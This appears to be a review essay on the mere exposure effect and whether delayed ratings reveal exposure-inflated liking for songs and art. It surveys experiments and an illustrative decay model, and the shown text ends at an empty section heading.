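# Immediate and delayed ratings as a test of whether repeated exposure has inflated liking for creative work

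## What an exposure-inflated preference is, and why the time of a rating might reveal it

People often come to like a thing more simply because they have encountered it before, without any reward or new information. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect and have found it with nonsense words, photographs, paintings and music. It makes ratings of creative work harder to interpret, since a high rating may reflect both the work itself and how often the rater had already encountered it. One proposed way to separate the two is to have people rate the work twice, once in the same session as the last exposure (an immediate rating) and again hours, days or weeks later (a delayed rating).

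Suppose a listener hears a new song eight times in a day and then rates it 6 out of 7, when she would have rated it 4 on first hearing. How much of the 6 is due to the song itself rather than to repeated exposure?

### What counts as inflation

The comparison is with the rating she would give without the extra plays. She has already heard the song eight times, so a researcher has to estimate this counterfactual rating from comparable people who are hearing the song for the first time. Here that rating is 4, so the extra plays have made a difference of two points.

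Part of that two-point increase may be justified. Perhaps on the fourth play she noticed that the bass line answers the vocal melody, and she likes the song better for it. If a friend had pointed this out before the first play, she would have given the song a 5 straight away. A rating is inflated by however much it exceeds what the same person, knowing the same things about the work, would give without the extra exposures. Her 6 is therefore inflated by one point, and the other point is an acquired taste.

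Arielli (2018), in *Acquired Taste*, distinguishes a weak sense of "acquired taste", in which people discover a taste or learn to appreciate something, from a strong sense, in which they mould their own preferences through habituation, conformity or deliberate effort. Arielli counts mere exposure among the ways taste forms, and it belongs with habituation in the strong sense. Here, "acquired taste" has the weak sense, that exposure helped someone notice what is there, because only that sense contrasts with inflation.

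The first rating is not necessarily the true one either. The psychologist James Cutting showed paintings to students for a few seconds at a time over a semester, without comment, and found that they preferred the ones he had shown most often. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, points out that the students mostly judged the paintings in under a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent two hours on average with a painting before judging it. The listener's 4 may be low because she had not yet taken in the song.

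Cutting concluded that exposure explains a good deal about which paintings enter the canon. In *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) drew nearly the opposite lesson from their own experiment. They repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian, and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work critics regard as kitsch. Liking fell with exposure for the Kinkades but not for the Millais paintings. The researchers take this to mean that repeated viewing reveals a painting's quality, and they propose as a rough rule that a work is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it.

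For their follow-up, they considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad pictures, but dropped them because the paintings grew on them. By their rule, this meant the paintings were not bad. But a mere exposure effect would also have made them grow fonder of the paintings, so their fondness alone can't show whether the cause was the paintings' quality or repeated exposure.

### How exposure raises liking, and by how much

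The modern literature starts with *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968), which brought together four kinds of evidence, two of them correlational. First, words with pleasant meanings appear more often in print. When 100 students picked the more favourable word from each of 154 pairs of opposites, they chose the more common word in all but 28 pairs. Second, people tend to like the things that common words name, such as familiar flowers, fruits and cities. Zajonc recognized that these correlations don't establish which causes which. People grow many roses because they like them, but they may also like roses because there are so many.

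The other two kinds of evidence came from experiments, one on the meanings people guess for unfamiliar words and symbols, the other on liking itself. In the word experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce made-up seven-letter words that Zajonc said were Turkish. Each person saw two words once, two twice, two 5 times, two 10 times and two 25 times, for about two seconds each time. Two more words were not shown until the end. Everyone then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or something good. Zajonc rotated the words so that each one appeared at every frequency across different people. All twelve got better ratings after 5, 10 or 25 showings than after none, one or two. The same was true of eleven of twelve Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and of nine of twelve photographs of men's faces, for which people rated how much they might like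 the man.

Some words got better ratings than others however often people saw them, so each rating reflected both the word and its repetition. Rotating the words across frequencies made it possible to separate the two effects by averaging over many people. That averaging isn't possible with one listener's rating of the song.

Zajonc also found that each additional exposure adds less. Ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one showing to two adds about as much as going from five to ten. The song's plays double three times between the first and the eighth. If repetition accounted for the whole two-point rise, each doubling would add two-thirds of a point, and she would reach the top of the scale, one point higher, at about 23 plays. By the same arithmetic, ten more plays do almost nothing for a song she has heard a thousand times,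 so inflation is mainly a concern for new work. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words.

Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, pooled the studies of the next twenty years and found a correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which psychologists usually call moderate. Exposure therefore accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in ratings. If half of a group had the exposures and half did not, the average ratings of the two halves would differ by a little over half a standard deviation. That is enough to reorder works of similar merit, but too little to explain most of what people like. The effect also varied a good deal with the kind of material, its complexity and the length of each exposure.

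Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, fitted 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking first rises with repetition and then falls, forming an inverted U. They found this shape for visual material but not for sounds, which might suggest that liking for a song can keep rising indefinitely.

One experiment close to the song case makes that doubtful. In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) played 15-second orchestral excerpts 2, 8 or 32 times. Straight afterwards, 40 students rated these and some unheard excerpts on a 7-point scale. Half of the students had to name the lead instrument, so they listened closely. Their liking peaked at eight plays and by 32 had fallen back to the level of the unheard excerpts. The other half heard the music quietly in one ear while they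 followed a story in the other, and their liking was still rising at 32 plays. A pooled curve for sounds that mixes the two kinds of listening could easily hide the fall in liking among close listeners.

The close listeners' average ratings ranged from a low of 3.50 to a peak of 4.65, a gap of 1.15 points. The imagined listener's two-point rise is large by comparison, though individuals vary around an average.

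The number of plays is also an incomplete measure of exposure because its effect may depend on how often other songs were played. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, replicated the basic finding with 0, 1, 3 and 9 exposures, then varied how often people saw the other items in the series. An item seen nine times was liked more if the others had appeared less often, and less if they had appeared more often. The absolute count made no significant difference in that experiment. Eight plays in a day may therefore increase liking for a song more if the other songs were each played once than if they were played just as often.

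Mrkva and Van Boven also found that repetition makes opinions more extreme. This could also explain the Kinkade result, since viewers who mildly disliked the paintings may have come to dislike them more without seeing anything new in them.

Repeated exposure does not always raise liking. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults, in which people rated faces five to ten minutes after seeing some of them repeatedly. Repetition did not raise liking in any of the experiments. Chow's team suggests that people may hesitate to say they dislike someone because of their face, a hesitation they probably would not feel about a song. That may be right, but a researcher who wants to measure inflation in some body of work should first check that exposure raised liking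 for that work.

### Rating now and rating later

Inflation does more harm when ratings decide what gets made next. Developers can use audience ratings to train a system that generates songs, pictures or stories. People rate a batch of its works, and the developers turn the ratings into a score, often with a second model that learns to predict how people would rate a new work. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score doesn't record why a rating was high. Suppose people rate song A 6 after eight plays but would have rated it 4 after one, and the whole difference is inflation. They rate song B 5 after one play. Training pushes the system towards songs like A, although people hearing both for the first time would prefer B. If the same system also chooses what people hear, playing A again raises its score without improving the song. Exposure to earlier works may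 also inflate ratings of new ones. Nanay cites an experiment in which people who had seen several faces came to prefer a composite of them that they had never seen, though he knew of no comparable experiment on artworks.

This is why a test that needs only a second rating is appealing. In its simple form, a researcher takes an immediate rating, keeps the work away from the rater for a while, asks for another rating, and interprets any drop as inflation. If the listener rates the song 6 tonight and 5 next week, without hearing it in between, the researcher estimates the inflation at one point.

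Write *A* for the liking that rests on what she has found in the song and *E* for the part that repetition has added. Tonight's rating is *A*₀ + *E*₀ and next week's is *A*₁ + *E*₁, so the drop between them is

(*A*₀ − *A*₁) + (*E*₀ − *E*₁).

This equals *E*₀, the inflation in tonight's rating, if appreciation (*A*) has stayed the same and the exposure effect (*E*) has gone to zero. The test assumes both, because it can't rely on errors cancelling by chance.

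For the listener, *A* is 5 and *E* is 1 tonight, so she rates the song 6. If *E* has disappeared by next week, she rates it 5, and the test correctly measures one point of inflation. If *E* has only fallen to 0.6, she would rate the song 5.6 on a fine enough scale, and the test would measure 0.4 of a point instead of one. If *E* has disappeared but she has also forgotten about the bass line, her rating drops by two points, and the test counts the forgetting as inflation. The test can also be affected by satiation, a fall in liking through repetition that may recover after a break. If she were tired of the song tonight, she could rate it higher next week, and the test would show no inflation.

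The assumption needs examining before anyone relies on the test. Zajonc took his ratings soon after the last showing, asked "Are these effects stable?", and left the question to later work. According to Szpunar and colleagues, Bornstein's review found that the exposure effect was stronger when there was some delay between exposure and rating, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. How long *E* lasts presumably depends on what produces it. One candidate is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in something familiar. She can mistake this ease for liking, and may correct for it if she remembers where it came from.

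## How exposure changes liking, and how long each effect should last

If processing fluency inflates a rating, the effect of a delay depends on how long the fluency lasts and whether people keep mistaking it for liking.

### Ease mistaken for liking

People like pictures more when they are easier to see, even when the ease doesn't come from repetition. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*. In one experiment they showed either a matching or a non-matching cue before each picture, and in another they varied the contrast between the figure and its background. In both, people judged the easier-to-see pictures prettier.

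The ease that comes from repetition can last a long time. Cave and Squire (1992), in *Intact and long-lasting repetition priming in amnesia*, had patients with amnesia name pictures as quickly as they could, then later name the same pictures mixed with new ones. At least 7 days later, the patients still had a normal speed advantage on the old pictures, although their ability to recognize them was very poor. This suggests that the ease can last longer than the memory of its source. In people with normal memory, researchers have detected a similar advantage up to 48 weeks after a single viewing. These studies measured naming speed rather than liking, so they only make it plausible that inflated liking could last for weeks.

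Psychologists disagree about how ease of processing turns into liking. On one view, ease is itself pleasant, so the boost to a rating should fade only as fast as the ease does. On the other, developed by Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino, a person feels the ease and looks for a cause. If someone has just asked her how much she likes a song, she is likely to attribute the ease to liking it. But if she knows she has heard the song eight times today, she can attribute the ease to repetition and discount it.

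The second view predicts that exposure should increase liking most when people don't know they have been exposed. An early experiment by William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, which Szpunar and colleagues describe, was consistent with this. People saw each polygon five times, for a thousandth of a second each time. When given pairs of one old and one new polygon, they preferred the old one 60 percent of the time but identified it as familiar only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

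In 1992, Bornstein and D'Agostino compared noticed and unnoticed exposures in two experiments. They showed people polygons, abstract line figures and photographs for either 5 milliseconds, too briefly to perceive consciously, or 500 milliseconds. The 5-millisecond exposures raised liking significantly more for all three kinds of image. Discounting would explain this, but so might boredom, because the longer exposures gave people a hundred times as long to tire of each image.

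Other researchers have had trouble getting any effect from exposures that people can't recognize. Fox and Burns found none in three experiments in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*. Mrkva and Van Boven cite several more recent papers in which the effect was smaller or absent when people were unaware of the exposure. These results weaken the case for discounting. Still, if remembering an exposure reduces its effect, a delayed rating could be more inflated than an immediate one even if unnoticed exposures do nothing.

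To see how, take the listener from the earlier example, whose rating of 6 contains one point of inflation. Let *F* be the number of points that ease would add if she made no correction, and *d* the share that she discounts. The inflation is then

*E* = *F*(1 − *d*).

Suppose that tonight *F* is 2 and she discounts half of it, which gives the one point. By next week the ease has hardly faded, so *F* is 1.8, but she has mostly forgotten the plays and *d* is down to 0.1. *E* is then 1.62, and she rates the song about 6.6 although she hasn't heard it since. The simple test would estimate the inflation in her first rating as minus 0.6 points. If she instead remembers the plays perfectly and still discounts half, *E* is 0.9 and the test gives 0.1 points. The test gets close to the right answer only once *F* has faded.

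More generally, delay increases the effect if the undiscounted share, 1 − *d*, grows by a larger factor than *F* shrinks. In the example, 1 − *d* grows by a factor of 1.8 while *F* falls by a tenth.

It's less clear that memory fades first in people without amnesia. When healthy adults saw pictures several times, the extra naming speed they gained from the repetitions was gone after a month but the extra recognition remained, which is the reverse of the order the argument depends on. A song that someone has chosen to play eight times is also hard to forget. Songs half-heard in a shop are easier to forget, but the listener may never have been aware of hearing them, so there would be no correction for a delay to remove. Delay should increase the effect most for work that people remember encountering today but won't remember next month, such as one picture among hundreds in a feed.

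### Boredom that wears off

The psychologists Daniel Berlyne and David Stang explained the rise and fall of liking with two opposing processes. New things make people slightly wary, and this wariness fades as they learn that the thing is harmless. But repetition also bores them. Liking rises while the fading of wariness outweighs the boredom, and falls once the boredom outweighs it. Unlike the fluency explanation, this two-factor account doesn't depend on whether people know where a feeling came from.

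Szpunar and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in three experiments, the second of which used orchestral excerpts. Each student heard six pieces, two at each of three play counts, and rated how much they liked those and six unheard pieces. They then rated, also from 1 to 7, how sure they were that they had heard each piece before. The close listeners' task varied across experiments, but the background listeners always followed the story, pressing buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and".

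| Experiment | Music | Plays | Close listeners' task | Close listeners' liking | Background listeners' liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50 students) | Piano sequences of 5 to 9 notes, in no key | 4, 16, 64 | Count the notes | Flat | Rose |
| 2 (40 students) | 15-second orchestral excerpts | 2, 8, 32 | Name the lead instrument | Rose, then fell back | Rose |
| 3 (60 students) | Seven-note sequences on six instruments | 4, 16, 64 | Name the instrument | Rose slightly, then slipped | Rose |

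The results of the first experiment look like discounting. People who listened closely became almost certain which piano sequences they had heard, giving recognition ratings of 6.70 to sequences played 64 times and 1.72 to new ones, but repetition did not increase their liking. People who heard the sequences in the background could barely tell old ones from new, yet they liked the repeated ones more.

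The other two experiments fit less well. People who listened closely to the orchestral excerpts liked them more after only two plays, even though they already recognized them with some confidence. Among people who heard them in the background, liking and recognition rose together. Recognition went with lower liking only after many plays, when it was nearly certain, and boredom explains the lower liking at least as well.

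Szpunar and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid explanation. Repeated exposure to simple material, such as the piano sequences, only makes it easier to process, and people discount that ease if they remember the exposures. With real music, people also learn its structure, and they like it more until they have nothing left to learn and get bored. If this is right, some of the early rise in liking among close listeners was appreciation, which shouldn't count as inflation.

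Their results also suggest that boredom is a bigger problem with creative work than with laboratory shapes. Liking fell most steeply for the most realistic music, although those students heard only half as many pieces in total as those in the other two experiments. In an earlier experiment by Zajonc and others, liking for reproductions of artworks rose up to five exposures and then fell steadily, whereas liking for nonsense syllables and photographs of men kept rising. The researchers suggest that liking may have to rise a lot at first before it can fall a lot.

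All of these students rated the music within minutes of hearing it. The two-factor account implies that a later rating would be higher if boredom wears off before the sense of safety does. A listener who has learned that a song is harmless has little reason to become wary of it again within a week, so the main unknown is how fast boredom wears off.

The evidence on how quickly people recover from satiation is mixed. *Desire over Time*, Redden's 2015 review of satiation research, describes an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. Seven days was apparently long enough for them to recover each time. In another experiment, which Redden helped run, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times and had hardly recovered three weeks later. Favourite songs are an unusual case, because listeners already know them well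 and have a lot of enjoyment to lose. Even so, the result suggests that a week may not be enough for music.

Redden reports that people tire of something more slowly when they consume it slowly or with breaks. Eight plays in one day should therefore bore a listener more than eight plays over two months, and lower her immediate rating more. An immediate rating after the one-day session can look free of inflation only because boredom has offset it.

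Boredom also seems to depend partly on memory, not just on elapsed time. People with amnesia show less satiation. Satiation increased when experimenters altered a running clock so that less time seemed to have passed since people last had something. Redden concludes that people partly construct their boredom in the moment, based on how much they think they have had and how recently. On this view, both boredom and discounting depend on remembering the exposures, so forgetting them would remove both of the things that lower a rating but leave the ease that exposure created.

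Boredom and discounting could each explain why a rating rises after a break, but they differ mainly in timing. If boredom was lowering the rating, liking could recover within days, while the listener still remembers every play, whereas with discounting, ratings should rise only after her memory of the plays has weakened. A researcher might be able to tell the two apart by asking about recognition at the second rating, but not if boredom also depends on memory.

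### Standing out from the rest

Under both accounts so far, eight plays of a song have the same effect whatever else the listener heard. Mrkva and Van Boven's explanation for why the other songs matter is that something stands out when people encounter it more often than the things around it, and people like things that stand out.

The same researchers, who had found no significant effect of the absolute count in one experiment, ran another with 400 adults that separated contrast from repetition in a different way. One group saw a mixed series, with some items appearing nine times, some three times and some once. Three other groups each saw a series in which every item appeared equally often. On a scale from −3 to 3, the mixed group rated items they had seen nine times 0.48 and items they had seen once −0.04, a gap of 0.52. The gap between the group that saw everything nine times and the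 group that saw everything once was only 0.22, so repetition without contrast still increased liking, but by less than half as much.

Participants also rated how much each item had stood out and how easy it was to process. Standing out statistically accounted for more of the rise in liking than ease did. Mrkva and Van Boven acknowledge that this analysis can't establish causation. They also note that people judge ease by comparison too, so the contrast result doesn't rule out fluency as an explanation.

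They took all their ratings after the slideshows, so we can only infer what the account predicts for a delay, and the prediction depends on when the comparison happens. If the song stood out on the day and the listener formed a firm liking for it then, the liking could persist like any other opinion, and a second rating a week later would show little change.

She might instead compare the song with whatever she has heard up to the moment she rates it. Suppose she played it eight times today and seven other songs once each, so it made up 8 of her 15 plays. If she hears 85 plays of other songs over the next week, its share falls from about half to 8 percent. The song no longer stands out, and her rating may drop even though she has forgotten nothing. If she hears no other music that week, the share is still 8 in 15 and the rating stays up. Two listeners with the same eight plays and the same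 seven-day gap could give different second ratings because of what else they listened to.

### A passing lift in mood

A delayed rating should be free of the inflation, as the simple test assumes, if the inflation comes from something short-lived, such as a good mood. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, found signs that repetition can put people in a good mood. They flashed Chinese characters at 74 students for 5 milliseconds at a time, either 25 different characters once each or 5 characters five times each. The students shown the repeated characters then reported being happier, averaging 3.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 for the others.

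A second experiment, with 205 students, tested whether the effect spread to other items. Students who had seen repeated items gave higher liking ratings to everything, including shapes of a kind they had not seen. This is hard to explain by fluency, because nothing had made those shapes easier to process.

A lift in mood like this presumably passes within hours, so it wouldn't affect a rating taken the next week. Neither would the brief effect of hearing a word or tune that makes related ideas come to mind more readily. (Psychologists call that priming too, but it is much shorter-lived than the repetition priming that Cave and Squire measured.) If mood raises every rating in a session equally, it won't change which of two songs a listener prefers that evening, but it will make her ratings look high compared with those of people new to the music.

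Mood is unlikely to be the main source of inflation, though. In the second experiment, students liked the characters or shapes they had seen about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than items of the unfamiliar kind, and a general lift in mood can't account for that difference. Szpunar and colleagues point out that this line of work concerns exposures too brief to notice, which are rare outside laboratories. *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* describes four experiments in which researchers put people in good or bad moods before or after the exposures. People's moods changed as intended and the exposure effect appeared, but mood made no difference to it. The experiments didn't test whether repetition itself cheers people up, so mood may still contribute a little.

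### An illustrative model of familiarity and boredom

A simple model shows what happens when a boost from familiarity and a penalty from boredom fade at different rates. It is an illustration, with invented numbers:

*L* = *q* + *a* · ln(1 + *n*) · exp(−*t*/*T*₁) − *b* · *n* · exp(−*t*/*T*₂)

Here *L* is the rating that a listener gives *t* days after the last of *n* plays, and *q* is the rating she would give without those plays. The second term is the boost from familiarity, which grows with the logarithm of the number of plays, in line with Zajonc's finding, and falls to 37 percent of its initial size after *T*₁ days. The third term is boredom, which grows in proportion to the number of plays and falls to 37 percent of its initial size after *T*₂ days. The model holds *q* fixed, so it assumes that the listener doesn't learn anything about the song or forget it. It also leaves out discounting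 and the other songs she hears.

Let *q* = 4, *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.08 and *n* = 10, with familiarity fading slowly (*T*₁ = 60 days) and boredom quickly (*T*₂ = 2 days). Right after the tenth play, familiarity adds 0.5 × ln 11, or 1.20 points, and boredom subtracts 0.80, so she rates the song 4.40. A week later, familiarity still adds 1.07 but boredom subtracts only 0.02, so she rates it 5.04.

Her rating without the plays would have been 4 on both occasions, so the first rating is inflated by 0.40 and the second by 1.04. The simple test gives an inflation of −0.64. A developer who switched from immediate to delayed ratings to avoid inflation would have more than doubled it.

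Now change one number and let familiarity fade with *T*₁ = 1 day, as it might if most of the boost were mood:

| Days since the last play | Rating if familiarity fades slowly (*T*₁ = 60) | Rating if familiarity fades fast (*T*₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 4.87 | 3.87 |
| 7 | 5.04 | 3.98 |
| 30 | 4.73 | 4.00 |
| 66 | 4.40 | 4.00 |

When familiarity fades fast, the rating drops by 0.42 in a week, very close to the true inflation of 0.40, so the test works. It works less well after two days, when the drop is 0.53, because some boredom is left after most of the boost has gone.

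When familiarity fades slowly, the delay must be very long to help. The rating peaks at about six days and doesn't return to its initial 4.40 until day 66. A delayed rating taken that day would match the immediate one, so the test would detect no inflation, although both ratings are 0.40 too high. The inflation takes about five months to fall below a tenth of a point.

The slow-fading version also changes which songs rate highest. Suppose three songs have the same *q* of 4 and differ only in how often she hears them: 2, 8 or 32 times, the counts from the orchestral experiment. Straight afterwards, the model gives ratings of 4.39, 4.46 and 3.19, which rise and then fall with exposure, as they did among the close listeners. A week later it gives 4.48, 4.96 and 5.48, so the song she heard most has moved from last to first.

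That reversal depends on boredom clearing within days, which the experiment with the favourite chorus puts in doubt. If boredom fades as slowly as familiarity, with *T*₁ and *T*₂ both at 60 days, the rating of the song with ten plays falls from 4.40 to 4.36 in a week, and the test detects a tenth of the inflation. The immediate rating is 4.40 in all of these versions, so a researcher can't use it to tell which one applies.

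## What experiments found when liking was rated at once and after a delay

Researchers have to take ratings at more than one delay to find out how fast familiarity and boredom fade. Psychologists have run a few such experiments, with materials ranging from abstract shapes to salty water, and got conflicting results.

The important measure in each experiment is the exposure effect at a given delay. This is how much people like something they encountered earlier, minus the first-encounter baseline, which is how much comparable people like it when they first encounter it on the day of the rating. Without this baseline, an experiment can show that ratings changed during the delay, but not how inflated they were before or after it.

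### Preferences that lasted

Seamon, Brody and Kauff (1983), in *Affective discrimination of stimuli that are not recognized*, showed 64 students ten shapes, each five times for 5 milliseconds. The students then chose between old and new shapes at once, after a day or after a week. They preferred the old shape on 60.5 percent of trials in the immediate test, 60.0 percent after a day and 65.0 percent after a week. Their recognition of the shapes stayed close to guessing throughout.

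The new shapes serve as the baseline, so these percentages measure the exposure effect directly. To compare them with other studies, suppose that liking varies along a bell curve. A preference rate *p* then corresponds to a gap in liking of

*g* = √2 · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the curve. The three gaps are 0.38, 0.36 and 0.54. The last is about the size of the average effect in Bornstein's review.

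The rise at a week was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to estimate it precisely. Ten choices from each of 64 students would make at most 640 choices per delay. With that many independent choices, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 4.5-point rise would run from about −1 to 10 points. If only a third of the students were tested at each delay, it would run from about −5 to 14 points, so the preference could have halved over the week or more than doubled.

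Even so, the result is a problem for the simple test. The preference was almost certainly inflation, because a student who has seen a shape for a total of 25 milliseconds and can't recognize it hasn't learned to appreciate it. Yet the test would have attributed none of the preference to exposure, since the preference was at least as strong after a week as on the day the shapes were shown.

This is roughly what lasting fluency predicts when nothing interferes with it. Students who didn't know they had seen the shapes had nothing to discount, and they had no time to get bored. The experiment therefore can't show whether a delay makes inflation worse by removing discounting or boredom, which is the main worry with songs. The effect may also be unreliable, since Fox and Burns found none with exposures below the recognition threshold.

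When people could see the exposures, a short delay made no detectable difference to their ratings. In *Learning mediates the exposure-attraction relationship*, Stang, Faranda and Tantillo (1977) had 36 undergraduates view nonsense syllables at various frequencies and rate how pleasant they were. Some rated them immediately, while others first did a mental task that the researchers expected would either help them rehearse the syllables or prevent them from doing so. In all three conditions, pleasantness ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Repetition therefore raised liking without the delay that earlier work had suggested it might need.

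Stang and colleagues did not find that the delay raised all the ratings equally, which would have left the exposure effect unchanged, or that it raised ratings of the often-seen syllables more than the others, which would have meant that the exposure effect had grown. However, the study had only 36 people, or 12 per condition if the groups were equal. A comparison of two groups of 12 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a large change in the exposure effect.

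Their results on memory are more useful. Recall rose with exposure just as pleasantness did, so people gave their highest ratings to the syllables they remembered best, even when they rated them immediately. If they had been discounting heavily, their liking should have leveled off after many exposures, as it did for the close listeners in Szpunar and colleagues' piano experiment. They may still have discounted somewhat, since people can remember a syllable without attributing its pleasantness to repetition.

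### A boost that faded

The best evidence for the simple test comes from music. Peretz, Gaudreau and Bonnel (1998), in *Exposure effects on music preference and recognition*, reported three experiments in which people listened to familiar and unfamiliar melodies. They later heard these melodies again, mixed with others that were equally familiar or unfamiliar but had not been in the first set. Half rated how much they liked each melody, and the other half said which ones they had heard in the first phase.

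Participants liked unfamiliar melodies more if they had heard them in the first phase. This fits Zajonc's finding that repetition matters mainly for new material. The second experiment varied the delay between the two phases, and the effect on liking faded sooner than recognition did.

So a boost to liking for music can fade while people still remember the music. For discounting to make a delayed rating more inflated, the memory would have to fade before the boost. Listeners who still recognized the melodies could keep discounting, and whatever had raised their liking was wearing off anyway.

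The liking effect's earlier disappearance doesn't show that it decays faster than the recognition effect, because a smaller effect becomes undetectable sooner at the same rate of decay. Suppose that the gap between old and new melodies starts at 0.4 standard deviations for liking and 2 for recognition, that both gaps halve every week, and that an experiment can detect gaps down to 0.3. The liking effect would become undetectable after about three days and the recognition effect after about 19. The two measures also partly concern different tunes, since recognition was best for the familiar melodies and the liking effect was in the unfamiliar ones.

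In the same invented example, the liking effect after three days is too small for the simple test to detect, even though three-quarters of it remains. To call the delayed rating free of inflation, a researcher has to show that the leftover effect is small, which takes more participants than showing that it isn't statistically significant.

Between the first phase and the test of the third experiment, Peretz and colleagues changed the melodies' timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes one instrument from another. They also varied the task people did while listening. Both changes markedly affected recognition but had little effect on liking.

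Changing a melody's timbre tests discounting without waiting for listeners to forget the melody. If remembering a melody reduces liking for it, then impairing recognition should increase liking. The change of timbre impaired recognition but hardly changed liking. The new timbre could also have made the melody harder to take in, which would have cancelled the increase. But the two effects would have to be about the same size, and the listening task results would still need a separate explanation.

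The timbre result also makes a first-encounter baseline harder to get. If hearing one version of a tune raises liking for another, people who have heard a cover or remix of a song can't give a true first-encounter rating of the song.

### Dislike that wore off

Repetition can also lower liking from the start, and liking can then recover during a delay. Stang studied this before the work on syllables, in *When familiarity breeds contempt, absence makes the heart grow fonder* (1975). Ten women rated 15 spices ten times, then four more times a week later. Their liking fell over the first ten ratings, was back at its starting level after the week, and then appeared to fall faster than before.

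The simple test would give the spices negative inflation, which is the right sign because repetition had pushed the ratings too low by the tenth tasting. Waiting corrected this, and the one-week rating was a better guide to what the women thought of a spice before they had been made to taste it repeatedly.

That reading uses the women's first ratings as the baseline for their ratings one week later. A group tasting the spices for the first time that day would have been a better check. Without one, a return to the starting level could mean either that repetition had no lasting effect or that some remaining boredom cancelled out a boost from familiarity.

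The illustrative model in the previous section produces a faster second fall even when almost all the boredom has gone, so the faster fall doesn't necessarily favour the second possibility, that the women were still partly bored. If boredom stays at 0.08 points per tasting and the familiarity coefficient, *a*, is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, liking falls from the start. The first four tastings add 0.16 points of familiarity and 0.32 of boredom, so the rating drops by 0.16. After ten tastings and a week's break, four more add the same 0.32 of boredom but only 0.03 of familiarity, because each extra exposure counts for less. The rating now drops by 0.29. The women may therefore have had less left to gain from getting used to the spices. But with ten people and four ratings, it's hard to be sure that the second fall really was faster.

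Murphy (1982), in *Effects of Exposure and Context on Hedonics of Olfactory-Taste Mixtures*, found a similar fall and recovery. Twelve people judged the pleasantness of five strengths of salt solution, five strengths of lemon-scented citral, and all 25 mixtures of the two. They went through the whole set twice in an hour, about 70 tastings in all, and judged the samples significantly more negatively the second time. About two weeks later, they judged the same samples significantly less negatively than before. Ten of them came back after a year, and their judgements had returned to their initial levels.

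This study is unusual for its long follow-up. If the ratings returned to their initial levels over the year, they were presumably still different after two weeks, and a researcher who stopped then would have mistaken a temporary change for a settled opinion. In a further experiment, Murphy found that changing only the context in which people tasted the citral altered how pleasant they found it. A second session therefore has to resemble the first, or the change of context can look like an effect of time.

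Neither taste study took ratings during the break, so liking may have recovered within an hour or only after most of the fortnight. Much of the recovery may also have been physical, since seventy sips of salt and lemon in an hour could dull or irritate the tongue in a way that has no obvious counterpart in listening to songs. Liking for the favourite chorus that Redden describes had hardly recovered after three weeks. The taste studies are good evidence that an immediate rating can be too low, but they give little guidance on how long to wait before asking about a song.

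### Paintings and unfamiliar music

The exposure effect tends to be weaker for paintings than for other kinds of picture, and Stang suspected that this was partly because of the timing of the studies. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* recounts Stang's point that most studies with paintings had left no delay between the first and second presentation. If people were still bored or discounting familiarity when they rated the paintings, those studies would have underestimated how much familiarity increases liking.

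Stang's suggestion is plausible, but paintings might show a weaker effect for other reasons. For instance, adults who have looked at pictures all their lives may have firmer opinions about them than about nonsense syllables. Testing the suggestion would require an experiment that shows the same paintings the same number of times and varies only the delay.

Stang's point is about a gap between presentations, whereas a delayed rating puts the gap after the last one. The two are similar, though, because a person who rates a painting a week later usually looks at it again to rate it. *When twice is better than once* describes two experiments in which younger and older adults saw some items twice in a row and others twice with different items in between. Only the spaced repeats raised liking. One explanation is that people are more likely to mistake ease of taking something in for liking when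 the ease surprises them, and it doesn't surprise them if they saw the item a moment ago.

If that is right, liking could be more inflated for a picture that still feels easy to process after a week than for one that feels easy after a minute. But those experiments repeated items within a single study session, so they don't show whether the ease is still strong enough a week later to affect liking.

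An experiment with contemporary classical music comes closer to the design needed to answer the question. In *Non-musicians recognize unfamiliar contemporary classical music excerpts with increasing repetition*, 23 people heard 32 excerpts on the first day, some once and some three times, and rated how much they liked them on a 7-point scale. They saw a title after each excerpt, except for those in the untitled group. On the second day they heard the same excerpts again, mixed with 32 new ones, and rated them all.

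The new excerpts show how the same people, on the same day, rate music they have not heard before. Subtracting those ratings from the ratings of the old excerpts gives the exposure effect on the second day, provided the two sets are equally likeable to begin with. Swapping the sets between listeners, as Zajonc did with words, would balance out any difference between them.

But this experiment was about titles, which makes its results hard to use as evidence about delay. Among excerpts that people correctly recognized, the difference in liking between one hearing and three was larger for titles that expressed a feeling than for titles that carried a meaning. The second day's excerpts had no titles, so if liking for an excerpt fell overnight, the cause could have been a fading effect of exposure or the absence of the title. Playing the same excerpts with the same titles on both days would have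 separated these explanations.

### What the reviews add

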